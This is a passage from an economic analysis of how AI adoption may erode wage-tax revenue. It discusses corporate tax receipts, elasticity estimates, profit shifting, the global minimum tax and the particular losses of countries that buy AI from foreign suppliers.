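Deducting past losses is reasonable in principle, because a company that loses $20 million one year and earns $20 million the next has made nothing over the two years. With this deduction, AI developers that spent years losing money will pay little tax on their first profits. But companies have some choice about when to use their losses. Bukovina, Lichard and colleagues (2023), in *Tax Loss Carry-Forwards and the Elasticity of Corporate Taxable Income*, studied the records of all corporate taxpayers in Slovakia around a reform that allowed firms to use past losses in more cases. Immediately afterward, many more companies reported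 incomes at the thresholds where their tax rate changed.

The $15 million booked abroad is the hardest to recover because the subsidiary's host country has the first claim to tax it. The Windfall Trust points out that shareholders can also put off personal tax on the rise in share price indefinitely by not selling.

### US profits and tax receipts in 2025 and 2026

Corporate profits in the United States recently rose sharply without a matching rise in tax. Pre-tax earnings grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30 percent, in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch* (2026). Taxing the whole increase at 21 percent would have raised about $250 billion more.

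Instead, US corporate tax receipts fell by $86 billion, or 24 percent, from a year earlier in the first nine months of fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. These are Congressional Budget Office (CBO) figures reported in The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

Receipts from wages rose over the same seven months. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) shows payroll and individual income taxes each up 5 percent, while corporate tax fell from $255 billion to $197 billion. The contrast was sharper in May, when corporate receipts were 67 percent lower than a year before and taxes withheld from pay rose from $247 billion to $286 billion, according to Bloomberg's *US refunds $22 billion tariffs, offsetting customs revenue* (2026). May alone is weak evidence, though, because most large companies make their quarterly payments in other months.

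In the United States, therefore, profits rose, as one would expect from the IMF's argument, but wage tax revenue did not fall. This is little evidence of whether AI is replacing employees, but it shows how far corporate tax receipts can lag behind profits.

Corporate receipts fell mainly because Republicans in Congress passed a budget act in 2025 that let companies deduct more of the cost of certain investments immediately. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for January 2026* (2026) attributes the drop to these deductions, which lowered companies' estimated payments and outweighed underlying growth in receipts. Without the law, higher profits would have brought in more tax.

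AI made the change more expensive. The chips, data centers and power supplies that technology companies are buying all qualify for the tax breaks, according to *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026). Congress did not design the tax breaks for AI, but the largest cloud computing companies are using them heavily.

The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank that generally favors higher taxes on corporations, examined 706 large companies with $1.88 trillion in domestic profits in 2025. According to its *Corporate America just paid its lowest tax rate in 40 years* (2026), their average federal tax rate was 10.4 percent, about half the statutory rate, and 114 of them paid no current federal income tax.

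Tax rates varied widely around that average. According to ITEP, 258 of the companies earned $683 billion and paid only 1.7 percent of it in tax. The other 448 must therefore have paid a little over 15 percent on average. The group saved nearly $200 billion by paying less than the statutory rate, and 25 companies received more than half of those savings. This helps explain why ITEP does not consider the 114 companies that paid nothing to be the biggest threat to the deficit (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tesla and 113 other companies paid no current federal income tax*).

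ITEP's rates are for current tax, and immediate write-offs postpone tax. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 million of servers a year and spreads their cost over four years in its accounts. In the first year, it deducts $100 million for tax but $25 million in its accounts, a difference of $75 million. The difference falls to $50 million in the second year, $25 million in the third, and zero in the fourth, when depreciation on four years of purchases also totals $100 million.

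If the company instead doubles its purchases every year, the difference grows from $75 million in the first year to $425 million in the fourth. US corporate tax receipts could therefore stay low as long as spending on data centers keeps accelerating. They should recover when spending levels off, but the government will have to borrow in the meantime.

Write-offs probably don't explain the whole gap between the expected $250 billion and the actual decline. The earnings figure may include profits that US companies made abroad and those of businesses whose owners pay the tax on their personal returns. The earnings and receipts also don't cover exactly the same period. Still, a government that expected AI profits to replace lost wage tax in the same year could face a large budget shortfall, even if it eventually collected much of the tax.

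### How much a higher rate would recover

After the shift to AI, the imaginary country taxed capital income of 50 at 15 percent and collected 0.75 less in total tax than before. Its government could raise the rate to try to recover the loss.

If capital income stayed at 50, raising the tax rate on it from 15 to 16.5 percent would increase revenue from 7.50 to 8.25, recovering the whole loss of 0.75.

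But if taxable capital income shrinks by 2 percent for each point added to the rate, an increase of 1.5 points reduces it by 3 percent, to 48.5. At 16.5 percent, the government collects 8.00, so it recovers only 0.50, or two thirds of the loss.

The government could make up the rest by raising the rate further. At about 17.3 percent, taxable capital income would be 47.7 and the tax would raise 8.25. Revenue in this example would keep rising until the rate reached 32.5 percent.

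Whether the government can recover everything depends mainly on how strongly taxable income responds:

| Taxable capital income lost per point of tax | Recovered at a rate of 16.5 percent | Rate that recovers the full 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.75 | 16.5 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.63 | 16.8 percent |
| 2 percent | 0.50 | 17.3 percent |
| 3 percent | 0.38 | 18.3 percent |
| 4 percent | 0.26 | none |

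With a response of 4 percent, the government can recover at most 0.50, at a rate of 20 percent. Above that rate, capital income disappears from the tax base faster than the higher rate can make up for it. Some rate will recover the whole loss if the response is weaker than about 3.6 percent, so the claim that corporate tax "cannot fully recover" the revenue is literally true only for stronger responses.

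### Estimates of how companies respond

Economists measure this response with the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage change in reported profit when the share of profit that companies keep after tax changes by 1 percent. Raising a tax from 15 to 16 percent lowers that share from 85 to 84 percent, a drop of about 1.2 percent. The example assumes that reported profit falls by 2 percent for each percentage point of tax, which implies an elasticity of about 1.7.

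Most published estimates are lower. *Corporate tax responsiveness varies across countries* (Patel, Bilicka and Seegert, 2026) reports an average of 0.79 for 16 countries and cites an estimate of about 0.89 for the United States. It summarizes *The Elasticity of Corporate Taxable Income Across Countries* (Agostini, Asatryan and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by 26 researchers who applied the same method to confidential tax returns in each country. The estimates ranged from 0.075 for Ecuador to 1.907 for Canada, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Tax Study Finds Small Rate Hikes Raise Revenue in 16 Countries* (2026).

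Some earlier estimates are much higher. *The Corporate Elasticity of Taxable Income* (2020) estimated an elasticity of about 3.5 over four years, using differences in tax rates within Switzerland, where local governments set part of the corporate tax. Companies moving between places accounted for only a small part of the change in taxable income, so most of it must have occurred in companies that stayed where they were.

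Applied to the imaginary country, these estimates give very different results:

| Estimate | Elasticity | Taxable income lost per point of tax | Share of the loss recovered at 16.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 0.075 | 0.1 percent | 99 percent |
| Average of 16 countries | 0.79 | 0.9 percent | 85 percent |
| United States | 0.89 | 1.0 percent | 83 percent |
| Canada | 1.907 | 2.2 percent | 63 percent |
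| Switzerland | 3.5 | 4.1 percent | 32 percent |

Only the Swiss estimate implies that no tax rate could recover the full loss. With the average elasticity, a modest increase in the corporate tax rate recovers most of the loss, and a slightly larger one recovers all of it. Even in Canada, raising the rate by one percentage point would increase revenue by an estimated 3.58 percent, EconoTimes reports. On this evidence, the two-thirds example is somewhat pessimistic for an average country.

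AI profits may respond more strongly to tax, however. The 16-country method relies on companies whose taxable income is close to zero. A company with a loss pays no tax on an extra dollar of income, while a profitable one pays the full rate, so companies that can adjust their figures tend to report profits near zero. The more companies report profits near that threshold, the higher the estimated elasticity. A large AI supplier with billions in profits is far above the threshold and has many more ways to move income between countries.

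The imaginary country's tax on capital is also much broader than a real corporate tax. It provides a third of the country's revenue, whereas corporate tax provides about 12 percent in developed countries, according to the Windfall Trust. If corporate tax provided 12 percent of the imaginary country's revenue, it would raise 2.70 and would have to raise 28 percent more to replace the lost 0.75. A government starting from the average OECD rate of 20.2 percent would need a rate of about 25.8 percent, even if companies did not change their behavior.

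With the average elasticity, that increase would recover about three quarters of the loss. It would recover slightly less than half if the corporate tax base shrank by 2 percent for each percentage point added to the rate. A narrower tax needs a larger rate increase to replace the same revenue, and companies' response then matters more.

Companies also reduce their taxable income when their tax rate rises. *How Do Firms Respond to Corporate Taxes?*, a study of US tax filings, reports that private firms cut taxable income by 9.1 percent in response to a 10 percent increase in their expected tax rate. About a third of the reduction came from changing the size of their operations, and two thirds from tax adjustments such as changing when they recorded revenue and costs.

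Taken literally, those figures would mean that increasing the tax rate from 15 to 16.5 percent, a 10 percent rise, raised no extra revenue. That is hard to reconcile with the US elasticity of about 0.89 that Patel and colleagues cite. The 10 percent probably refers to a change in the share of profit that firms keep, in which case the two estimates nearly match. The split between real changes and tax adjustments is informative under either reading. A government can limit changes in timing by tightening its own rules, without other countries' cooperation.

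Research on the 2017 US tax cut also suggests that real investment is the smaller part of the problem. *Tax Policy and Investment in a Global Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares companies that received larger and smaller cuts, then uses the results in a model of the whole economy. It estimates that the law raised domestic corporate investment by 10 percent in the short run and the capital stock by 6 percent in the long run. Yet the extra growth made up for little of the lost revenue. If the reverse also holds, a tax increase would noticeably reduce investment but still raise a good deal of revenue.

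Lower investment has an economic cost even if revenue goes up. According to EconoTimes, that cost averaged 32 cents for each additional dollar of corporate tax in the 16 countries. Patel and colleagues put the range at a few cents to nearly 80 cents. A country at the upper end might be better off replacing the lost wage tax from another source, even if corporate tax could replace all of it.

### Profit shifting and tax competition

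*Intangible Yet Real*, a chapter of the IMF's October 2026 *World Economic Outlook*, concerns multinational companies. The title refers to assets such as patents, software and brands, which a company can assign to a foreign subsidiary with little more than a contract. AI models are assets of the same kind. If a developer transfers its rights in a model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, customers can pay that subsidiary even though the engineers stay where they are.

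IMF staff studied the effects of corporate tax using statistical estimates and model simulations. They measured separately how differences in tax rates affect the income that multinationals report, where they invest and how much they invest. This matters to a finance minister because a country that loses only reported income keeps the factory, the jobs and the wage tax that it would lose if the investment left.

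The staff found that when a country raises its corporate tax rate by one percentage point relative to other countries, foreign companies put less money into building or buying businesses there. The cumulative loss of this foreign direct investment is about 0.5 percent of GDP over three years, Anadolu Agency reports.

In the imaginary country with an income of 100, an increase of 1.5 points would reduce foreign investment by about 0.75 over three years. That figure happens to equal the country's lost revenue, but the two are not comparable. If the missing investment would have generated wages and profits worth 20 percent of its value each year, the country would lose 0.15 of annual income and about 0.03 of annual tax revenue. Lower foreign investment therefore explains little of the shortfall at first, although the loss could build up over time. Revenue can fall much more quickly when companies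 move their reported profits elsewhere.

According to Anadolu Agency, multinationals produce more than 20 percent of world GDP but earn only about 15 percent of corporate profits. If so, most profit belongs to companies with few opportunities to shift it abroad, which fits the fairly low average elasticity. AI profits are likely to be an exception, since the leading suppliers sell worldwide.

Estimates of the revenue lost to profit shifting differ widely. The Windfall Trust cites studies that put it at $100 billion to $240 billion a year worldwide. The Standard's *IMF roots for corporate tax reforms to aid poor nations*, about an IMF paper from 2019, reports that countries outside the OECD alone lose about $200 billion a year, or 1.3 percent of their GDP. Both estimates can be right only if OECD countries lose very little. Researchers have to infer where companies would have recorded their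 profits if taxes were the same everywhere.

A government that keeps its own rate unchanged can also lose corporate tax revenue when a neighbor cuts its rate, because companies have a new reason to move profits there. An earlier IMF study found that when all other countries cut their rates by one percentage point, the typical country's corporate tax base shrinks by 3.7 percent, according to International Tax Review's *The IMF's new paper on spillovers*. Developing countries suffered particularly badly.

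A one-point cut everywhere else would reduce the imaginary country's taxable capital income from 50 to 48.15 and its revenue by 0.28. A three-point cut would reduce revenue by about 0.83, more than the country lost when AI replaced some of its employees. These figures are probably too high, because some capital income, such as rent on local housing, cannot move to another country. But they suggest that tax competition could reduce revenue as much as the shift from wages to profits.

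Governments now compete for investment through deductions as well as rates. The OECD reviewed tax changes from 2025 in 92 jurisdictions and found relatively few measures to raise revenue but many incentives for investment (Nordqvist, 2026, *OECD finds tax reforms favor investment while budget pressures grow*). A country can, for example, keep its statutory rate at 25 percent and still attract a data center by letting the owner deduct most of the cost.

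IMF staff found that stronger rules against tax avoidance protected revenue while supporting output, Anadolu Agency reports. One such rule limits the fees that a local company can deduct when it pays a related company abroad. With this rule, the insurer's home government could tax some of the $15 million that the insurer sent to its subsidiary.

### Immediate deduction and the cost of capital

The *Fiscal Monitor* finds that corporate tax makes capital more expensive, which implies that raising rates on the current tax base would increase the cost of capital further. As an alternative, the *Fiscal Monitor* suggests a tax on economic rent that lets companies deduct investment immediately.

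Immediate deductions reduce what the government collects at first, and they are the main reason US corporate receipts fell. But they also let the government charge a higher rate without discouraging investments that only just pay off.

The bakery's oven cost $10,000 and brought in $13,000 a year later. An ordinary corporate tax of 25 percent on the $3,000 gain raises $750. With immediate deduction, the same rate raises only $625 after allowing for interest. Increasing the rate to 30 percent would bring revenue back to $750, and the owner would still be willing to buy an oven that earned just the 5 percent return she needed.

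The design fails if the bakery can also deduct interest on money it borrowed for the oven. With tax at 25 percent, the owner of the break-even oven that brings in $10,500 still needs $7,500 after the immediate tax saving. If she borrows it at 5 percent, she pays $375 in interest, and deducting that saves another $94 in tax. The government has then subsidized an oven that earned no rent. Many countries limit interest deductions, and a tax on rent would have to remove or offset them.

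This tax could work well for AI suppliers that earn large rents. But it would raise little in RAND's scenarios where AI is cheap, and it would not stop companies from recording their rents in another country.

Governments may also be able to raise revenue without raising any rate, by improving tax collection. Lawder reports a *Fiscal Monitor* finding that countries at the 67th percentile of the IMF's measure of tax administration collect 1.7 percentage points of GDP more revenue than countries at the 33rd percentile. In the imaginary country, that would be 1.70, more than twice the loss from AI. Countries with strong tax offices probably differ in other ways, so a country that improved its administration might gain less. The comparison also covers all taxes, not just corporate tax. Still, a government that collects much less than its laws provide for could gain more from better collection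 than from a higher corporate rate.

### The global minimum tax

Governments can reduce companies' incentive to shift profits to lower-tax countries by agreeing on a minimum rate. The global minimum tax, which some countries began to apply in 2024, covers multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million. The 15 percent minimum applies separately in each country where a group operates. If a group pays 9 percent in one country, that country can charge the missing 6 percent. If it doesn't, another country where the group operates can collect the difference.

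More than 60 countries and territories have introduced the rules, according to Reuters. The OECD estimates that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4 to 3.4 percent of the world's corporate tax receipts.

In its July assessment, the OECD (2026) expects the tax to reduce profit shifting by 22.6 to 44.6 percent and increase global corporate tax revenue by 3.2 to 5.4 percent a year. The estimates compare a world with the tax to a hypothetical one without it, and the OECD cautions that the effects may take time. It also expects differences in effective tax rates between countries to shrink by 19 to 25 percent, which would leave companies less to gain from moving profits.

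The OECD separately used 2024 accounts to compare companies subject to the tax with companies outside its scope. Effective tax rates for companies subject to the tax rose relative to those for the other companies, and the OECD found no statistically significant fall in investment or employment. This evidence is encouraging but early, because companies plan large investments years in advance and a single year of accounts would miss many of the decisions the tax might change.

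Coordination at its present strength helps only modestly. If the imaginary country's corporate tax raised 2.70, as in the narrower example above, a gain of 3.2 to 5.4 percent would bring in 0.09 to 0.15, or about an eighth to a fifth of what it lost to AI. The minimum tax would also make the country's own tax increase raise more revenue. If half of the 2 percent response to each point of tax comes from profit shifting, and that half weakens by as much as the OECD expects profit shifting to fall, raising the rate to 16.5 percent in the broader example would recover 71 to 74 percent of the loss instead of 67 percent.

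The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* compares the first-year result with an earlier OECD estimate of a 6.5 to 8.1 percent gain, which it fell short of. Cato, a libertarian think tank, says the older models overstated profit shifting, assumed that nearly every country would join and left out exemptions that were inevitable in any political compromise. It counts about 55 of the original 140 jurisdictions as participants. The shortfall may shrink as more countries apply the rules, but the OECD's latest estimate of the eventual gain is still well below its earlier one.

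The treatment of US companies is a bigger problem for taxing AI profits. On 5 January 2026, the 147 countries and jurisdictions negotiating through the OECD agreed on a "side-by-side" arrangement. According to the tax news site RegFollower, it exempts groups from parts of the minimum tax if they are headquartered in a country whose own tax system qualifies. Bloomberg Tax's *OECD to Release Data on Impact of US Global Tax Carve-Out* (2026) describes the arrangement as removing US multinationals from key parts of the rules.

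Other countries can still apply their own minimum taxes to profits that US companies record within their borders, but they give up the power to charge extra tax when a US company records lightly taxed profits elsewhere. That power would have been useful against a US AI developer with a subsidiary in a tax haven. Under the new arrangement, the United States mostly decides whether such profits face further tax. Critics cited by RegFollower say that the deal locks in billions in lost revenue and that global tax reform efforts are moving from the OECD to the United Nations.

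The agreement also lets countries compete through tax breaks. Mondaq's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package* describes a provision that protects certain incentives tied to a company's spending or production in a country, on the reasoning that profit shifting is less likely when a company has to do real work there to qualify. That requirement is a sensible defense against paper transactions, but a country that wants a data center can still offer a generous incentive, and its neighbors will feel pressure to match it.

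The exemption does not completely shield the United States from the tax. *Global Ripple Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms* (Dyrda, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a minimum tax that the rest of the world adopts while exempting US companies, and finds that it still has negative effects on the US economy. In the model, companies from different countries are linked through technology and other intangible assets that they use in several countries at once, so taxing a foreign company at home can affect what it does in the United States.

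### A progressive global corporate tax

The Windfall Trust proposes building on the minimum tax with a global corporate tax whose rates rise with a company's profits, as income tax rates do for individuals in many countries. A company earning $100 billion might pay 30 percent or more, while a small business would continue to pay about 20 percent. International rules would set the rates for the largest and most profitable companies, and each country would decide how to tax the rest.

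The Trust would gradually raise the 15 percent minimum corporate tax rate, perhaps to 25 percent, which it suggests would bring in at least $400 billion a year. It would also let the countries where the biggest companies' customers live tax a larger share of those companies' profits, which would not change the total collected.

That figure is probably too high. The Trust presents it as a rough estimate and compares it with an OECD forecast that the 15 percent minimum would raise $155 billion to $190 billion. But in its first year, the minimum tax raised the equivalent of $90 billion to $124 billion. If the estimate for 25 percent were too high by the same proportion, the tax would raise roughly $230 billion to $260 billion. Companies would also gain more by escaping the rules altogether if the minimum were higher.

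Each government would keep more of the revenue from a higher corporate tax if all countries raised their rates together than if it acted alone. The fall in foreign investment that the IMF measured depends on a country's tax rate relative to other countries' rates, so a company could not avoid a shared increase by investing elsewhere. But some companies would still postpone profits or invest less, even if every country took part.

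The Windfall Trust acknowledges that large companies could split into smaller ones to stay in the lower brackets, and that lawsuits would be likely. It also acknowledges that many economists prefer low corporate taxes combined with higher personal taxes on shareholders, partly to avoid taxing the same profit twice. The Trust thinks that careful design could reduce most of these problems, and that they would matter less if AI greatly increased the share of income going to capital.

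A more basic weakness is that size is a poor measure of economic rent. An electricity company that earns 5 percent on $1 trillion invested in power plants makes $50 billion a year, but if investors require a 5 percent return, none of that is rent. If a software company earns $500 million a year on a $100 million investment, almost all of that profit is rent. Yet if the tax rate rose with total profit, the electricity company would be in a far higher bracket. The Trust justifies its proposal partly as a way of taxing rents, but to do that, the rate would have to depend on a company's return on its investment instead of its total profit.

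The politics are also difficult. Most of the companies in the top bracket would probably be American, and the January agreement has just exempted US companies from key parts of a much lower tax. The Windfall Trust expects tax specialists to be skeptical and calls its plan a long-term strategy rather than one for 2026. It hopes an economic upheaval would make governments more willing to cooperate, as the Second World War did before they created the postwar monetary system. Until governments cooperate, a country that loses wage tax revenue would have to set its corporate rate knowing that other countries might not follow.

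## Why countries that buy AI from abroad lose more

A higher corporate tax raises money only from profits that the country is allowed to tax. When a company buys AI from a foreign supplier, the buyer's government cannot tax most of the supplier's profit, whatever rate it sets.

### The permanent establishment rule

Under most tax treaties and many countries' domestic laws, a government can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment in its country. This is usually a fixed place of business, such as an office, branch, factory or mine. A building site usually counts too once it has lasted six to twelve months, as does an agent who regularly concludes contracts for the company. Treaties that follow the United Nations model also count employees who provide services in the country for more than about six months in a year.

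T20 South Africa's *Taxing the AI revolution*, from the network of think tanks that advises the G20, traces such rules to a "brick-and-mortar era". A company that wanted to sell much in a foreign country generally had to open premises there, where the tax office could visit and inspect the books.

An AI subscription seldom meets any of these tests. A law firm signs up on a website, sends its documents to a data center in another country and receives drafts back. The supplier has no office, staff or agent in the law firm's country. Under OECD guidance, a website is not a place of business, because it consists only of software and data. A server can count as one if the supplier owns or rents it and runs an essential part of its business on it.

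A data center inside the country could therefore give the government something to tax. *No Need to Reboot* (Plowgian, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four KPMG tax advisers, distinguishes model owners, which develop AI models, from hyperscalers, the large cloud companies that provide the computing power. A hyperscaler that owns a local data center has a much closer connection to it than a model owner that only buys computing time there.

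The KPMG advisers find that selling access to generative AI is fundamentally like selling other cloud services, and conclude that the tax rules need no radical change. This reassures companies that want to know which rules apply, but it does not help AI-using countries, which often have no right to tax the supplier under those rules. The advisers leave open whether the rules divide taxing rights fairly.

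Even a permanent establishment may bring in little tax, because a country can tax only the profit attributed to the local operation. Suppose a local data center costs $10 million a year to run, and its foreign parent pays it those costs plus 8 percent. The data center makes a profit of $800,000 and owes $200,000 in tax at a 25 percent rate, even if the AI running on its servers earns the parent $50 million. A local sales office that receives a small commission would also owe little tax.

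A foreign AI supplier's local subsidiary pays local tax, and the company that buys the AI pays tax on whatever it saves. Ieong and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they write that governments lose their taxing rights "entirely" if the profits go to companies with headquarters abroad. However, the supplier can usually arrange its business so that the subsidiary earns only a small part of the profit.

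### One company's tax bill

Suppose an accounting firm replaces staff who cost $500,000 a year with a foreign AI service that costs $200,000. The supplier has no permanent establishment in the country, and the country charges no withholding tax or digital services tax on such payments.

At a labor tax rate of 30 percent, the government loses $150,000. The firm's profit rises by the $300,000 it saves, and a 25 percent tax on that brings in $75,000. The government recovers half the lost labor tax and is $75,000 a year worse off.

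The firm deducts the $200,000 fee as a business cost, just as it deducted the wages it used to pay. But employees paid tax on those wages, and a domestic supplier would add the fee to its own taxable revenue. When the money goes abroad, the deduction still lowers the firm's taxable profit, but nobody else in the country reports the income, so the government loses $50,000.

If the supplier were domestic and its whole fee were profit, the government would collect that $50,000 and lose only $25,000. In practice, a supplier spends much of its fee on staff, chips and electricity. The government would tax some of that spending as other people's income, and some of it would go abroad.

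The price of the service matters a great deal:

| Annual AI fee | Saving taxed at home | Corporate tax gained | Net loss to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $450,000 | $112,500 | $37,500 |
| $200,000 | $300,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| $400,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | $125,000 |

Each additional $100,000 in fees costs the government $25,000. RAND found the opposite for the United States, where monopoly prices for AI help the budget because the suppliers' profits are taxable there. An AI-using country is better off when foreign suppliers compete and charge little, as long as its own companies keep the savings.

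Encouragingly, the price of using certain advanced models has dropped by more than 99 percent, according to the IMF note on the December 2025 workshop. But that is the price for a given amount of use, and a company's total bill can still grow if it uses far more AI or keeps moving to newer, more expensive models.

### The imaginary country with a foreign supplier

In the imaginary country, companies used AI to do work that had paid 5 in wages, and they kept the whole 5 as profit. If they instead pay 3 of the 5 to foreign AI suppliers, labor income still falls from 55 to 50, but capital income rises only from 45 to 47. The government collects 15.00 from labor and 7.05 from capital, or 22.05 in all. It loses 1.20, compared with 0.75 when all the profit stayed in the country.

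Raising the tax on capital from 15 to 16.5 percent now recovers about 40 percent of the loss, compared with two thirds when the profit stayed in the country. If taxable income again falls by 2 percent for each percentage point added to the tax, capital income shrinks from 47 to 45.59. The tax then brings in 7.52, which is 0.47 more than before the increase.

Most of the difference comes from the size of the loss. The tax increase raises almost as much as before (0.47 instead of 0.50) because it falls mainly on capital income unrelated to AI. But it has to offset a larger loss, and it cannot be applied to the 3 that went abroad.

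| Paid to foreign suppliers, out of 5 | Revenue lost | Recovered at a rate of 16.5 percent | Rate that recovers the full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 67 percent | 17.3 percent |
| 1 | 0.90 | 55 percent | 17.9 percent |
| 3 | 1.20 | 39 percent | 19.1 percent |
| 5 | 1.50 | 30 percent | 20.7 percent |

In each of these cases, the government can still recover the full loss if it raises the rate far enough. But with 3 paid abroad, no rate recovers it if taxable income shrinks by more than about 3 percent for each point of tax. The limit is higher, about 3.6 percent, when the profit stays at home.

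These losses range from 3.2 to about 6.5 percent of the country's revenue. The country would lose 8 percent, as in the Windfall Trust's harsher case for the OECD, only if its companies also lost profits they were already earning, for instance because customers left local accountants for a foreign AI service.

A finance ministry that watched only the labor share would underestimate the loss from buying AI abroad, because money paid to a foreign supplier is neither labor income nor capital income in the country that pays it. Labor receives 50 out of a total income of 97, or 51.5 percent, compared with 50 percent when the profits stayed at home. The labor share has therefore fallen less, even though the government has lost more.

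### Where the AI companies and their profits are

Plowgian and colleagues point out that American and Chinese companies dominate the most advanced AI. Their four examples of independent model owners are OpenAI and Anthropic, which are American, DeepSeek, which is Chinese, and Mistral, which is French. The six hyperscalers they list are all American (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) or Chinese (Tencent and Baidu). These lists are not exhaustive, but they include no companies from Africa, Latin America or Asia outside China.

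Spending on data centers is similarly concentrated. Technology companies including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft invested $230 billion in data centers in 2024, and forecasters expected another $320 billion in 2025. Some of these data centers are outside the United States, and they provide their host countries with construction work, property tax and some corporate tax. But a host country that taxes a data center on a small margin over its costs collects little of the income from the AI.

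So far, equipment suppliers have earned much of the profit. In the first three quarters of its 2026 fiscal year, through October 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia made more than $77 billion in profit on revenue of $148 billion, or about 52 cents on each dollar of sales. The KPMG advisers add that many companies in the AI supply chain expect to earn most of their profits in the future.

An AI-using country loses revenue even when its AI supplier makes no profit. If the accounting firm's supplier spent $220,000 to provide the $200,000 service, it would have no profit for any government to tax. The accounting firm would still deduct the $200,000, and its government would collect $50,000 less than if it taxed that money. Counting only AI companies' profits therefore understates what their customers' governments lose.

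Share prices suggest that investors expect large profits at a few American companies. Seven US technology companies, all with big investments in AI, make up roughly a third of the value of the S&P 500, according to Prospect. Their share was just over a fifth in 2022. These figures are only a rough guide to AI profits, because the seven also sell phones, cars and advertising, and investors may be wrong.

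The IMF note mentions economies of scale in computing and data, which are a reason to expect the concentration to last. A company that has already paid to develop a model can serve another million customers at relatively low cost, while a smaller rival has to recover similar development costs from fewer sales. The participants feared that concentration would increase inequality between countries as well as within them. The Windfall Trust thinks two to ten dominant companies in each industry could eventually capture most future growth. It also says the largest digital multinationals already pay tax at rates well below the OECD average of 20.2 percent.

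The Trust's main example is Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, which it thinks could be one of a few companies that replace tens of millions of drivers. Waymo would be easier to tax than a company that sells online subscriptions. It needs cars, depots and people to clean and repair the cars, so it could hardly operate in a foreign city without a permanent establishment. But its local company could pay the parent a large license fee for the driving software and deduct it, leaving a modest profit to tax.

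There is less evidence on actual payments for foreign AI. *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an IMF working paper by Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), shows that international trade in services has grown, become more digital and become concentrated in fewer sectors, companies and countries. It also describes both parts of the problem. Countries lack the right to tax some digital income, and companies use deductible service fees to shift profit.

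These trends cover services in general. Trade statistics usually group AI subscriptions with web hosting, software development and other computer services, so they do not show how much a country spends on AI from abroad. They can also mislead about where the money ends up, because a European customer may pay an American supplier's Irish subsidiary. A tax office could learn more by asking domestic companies to list payments for foreign cloud and AI services separately on their tax returns.

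### When an AI-using country loses less

The accounting firm example leaves out what happens to its former staff. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that displaced workers are unlikely to leave the labor market permanently. If the former staff found new jobs paying a total of $250,000, half their old pay, the government would collect $75,000 from them and lose no revenue overall. If the AI fee were $400,000, they would have to earn about $417,000, or 83 percent of their old pay, for the government to break even.

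The same is true of the imaginary country. When profits stay at home, revenue recovers once displaced workers earn half of their lost pay elsewhere. When 3 of the 5 in profit goes abroad, they have to earn 80 percent of it. If they all found work at their old pay, revenue would be 23.55, slightly more than before AI, even though the country bought its AI from abroad. ITIF's objection can therefore hold for AI-using countries too, but only if displaced workers recover much more of their lost pay than they would need to if profits stayed at home.

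Competition may force the accounting firm to pass its savings on to customers. If it cuts its prices by the full $300,000, its profit does not rise and the government loses the $75,000 in corporate tax.

But the customers then have $300,000 more to spend on other things. If they spent it all on local goods and services, and the companies producing them hired people who would otherwise be out of work, the money would become new wages and profits. At the imaginary country's average tax rate of 23.25 percent, the government would collect about $70,000, nearly as much as the corporate tax it lost. If half the money went on imports, it would collect about $35,000. Lower prices therefore reduce total tax revenue by less than they reduce the firm's own tax bill, especially in a large economy that makes most of what it consumes.

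AI may also increase the profits of companies that use it but don't develop it. According to *How governments might respond to the economic upheaval*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, transformative AI will probably create enormous economic rents even in countries with no AI companies. For example, a bank with few competitors could replace much of its office staff with AI and keep its fees the same. The bank's license and customers tie it to the country, so the government could tax the extra profit fairly heavily without driving the bank away.

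According to the essay, such countries would be well placed if they could tax these rents effectively, but that would be hard to do. In the accounting firm's case, the government would have to tax the $300,000 saving at 50 percent to recover all the lost labor tax. If the AI fee were $400,000, even a 100 percent tax on the saving would not recover it all. AI suppliers also have a reason to raise their prices when they see how much their customers save, and each increase moves some of the rent abroad.

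Some of the suppliers' profits may return to the AI-using country through its investors. A Dutch pension fund that owns shares in an American technology company receives dividends, and its members eventually pay income tax on their pensions. This helps countries with large savings invested abroad, although they may not collect the tax until decades after the wages disappear. A country whose households own few foreign shares recovers little tax this way.

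Slow adoption would also delay the loss. Participants in the IMF's exercise considered two five-year scenarios, both with rapid technical progress. In one, regulation, infrastructure and company organization slow the use of AI. In the other, AI spreads quickly through services and industry, and more of the job losses come early. According to the IMF note, advanced economies are likely to capture more of the gains because they are better prepared and have better access to AI. Countries with poor access would probably lose fewer jobs at first, but AI would also add less to their growth.

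### Why an index ranks Germany, the United States and Japan highest

*AI冲击劳动税基 德美日风险最高 新兴市场承压小* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (CFi), reports a September 2026 ranking that seems to contradict the IMF. In the ranking, Germany, the United States and Japan have the tax systems most exposed to AI, followed by Sweden, France and others, while emerging markets face a much smaller shock. The article attributes the ranking only to a recent research report whose institution and authors it does not name, so the ranking deserves less weight than one whose data and method other researchers can check.

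The index combines four measures: exposure to AI, the labor share, reliance on labor taxes, and the weakness of public finances. Rich countries score highly because they have more office work and collect much of their revenue from employment. Kraemer, chief economist of the German bank LBBW, shows in *The fiscal consequences of AI* (2026) that income taxes and social contributions provide more than half of tax revenue in almost all the countries he compares. He counts all of this as revenue from employment, which overstates the share at risk because some income tax falls on capital income.

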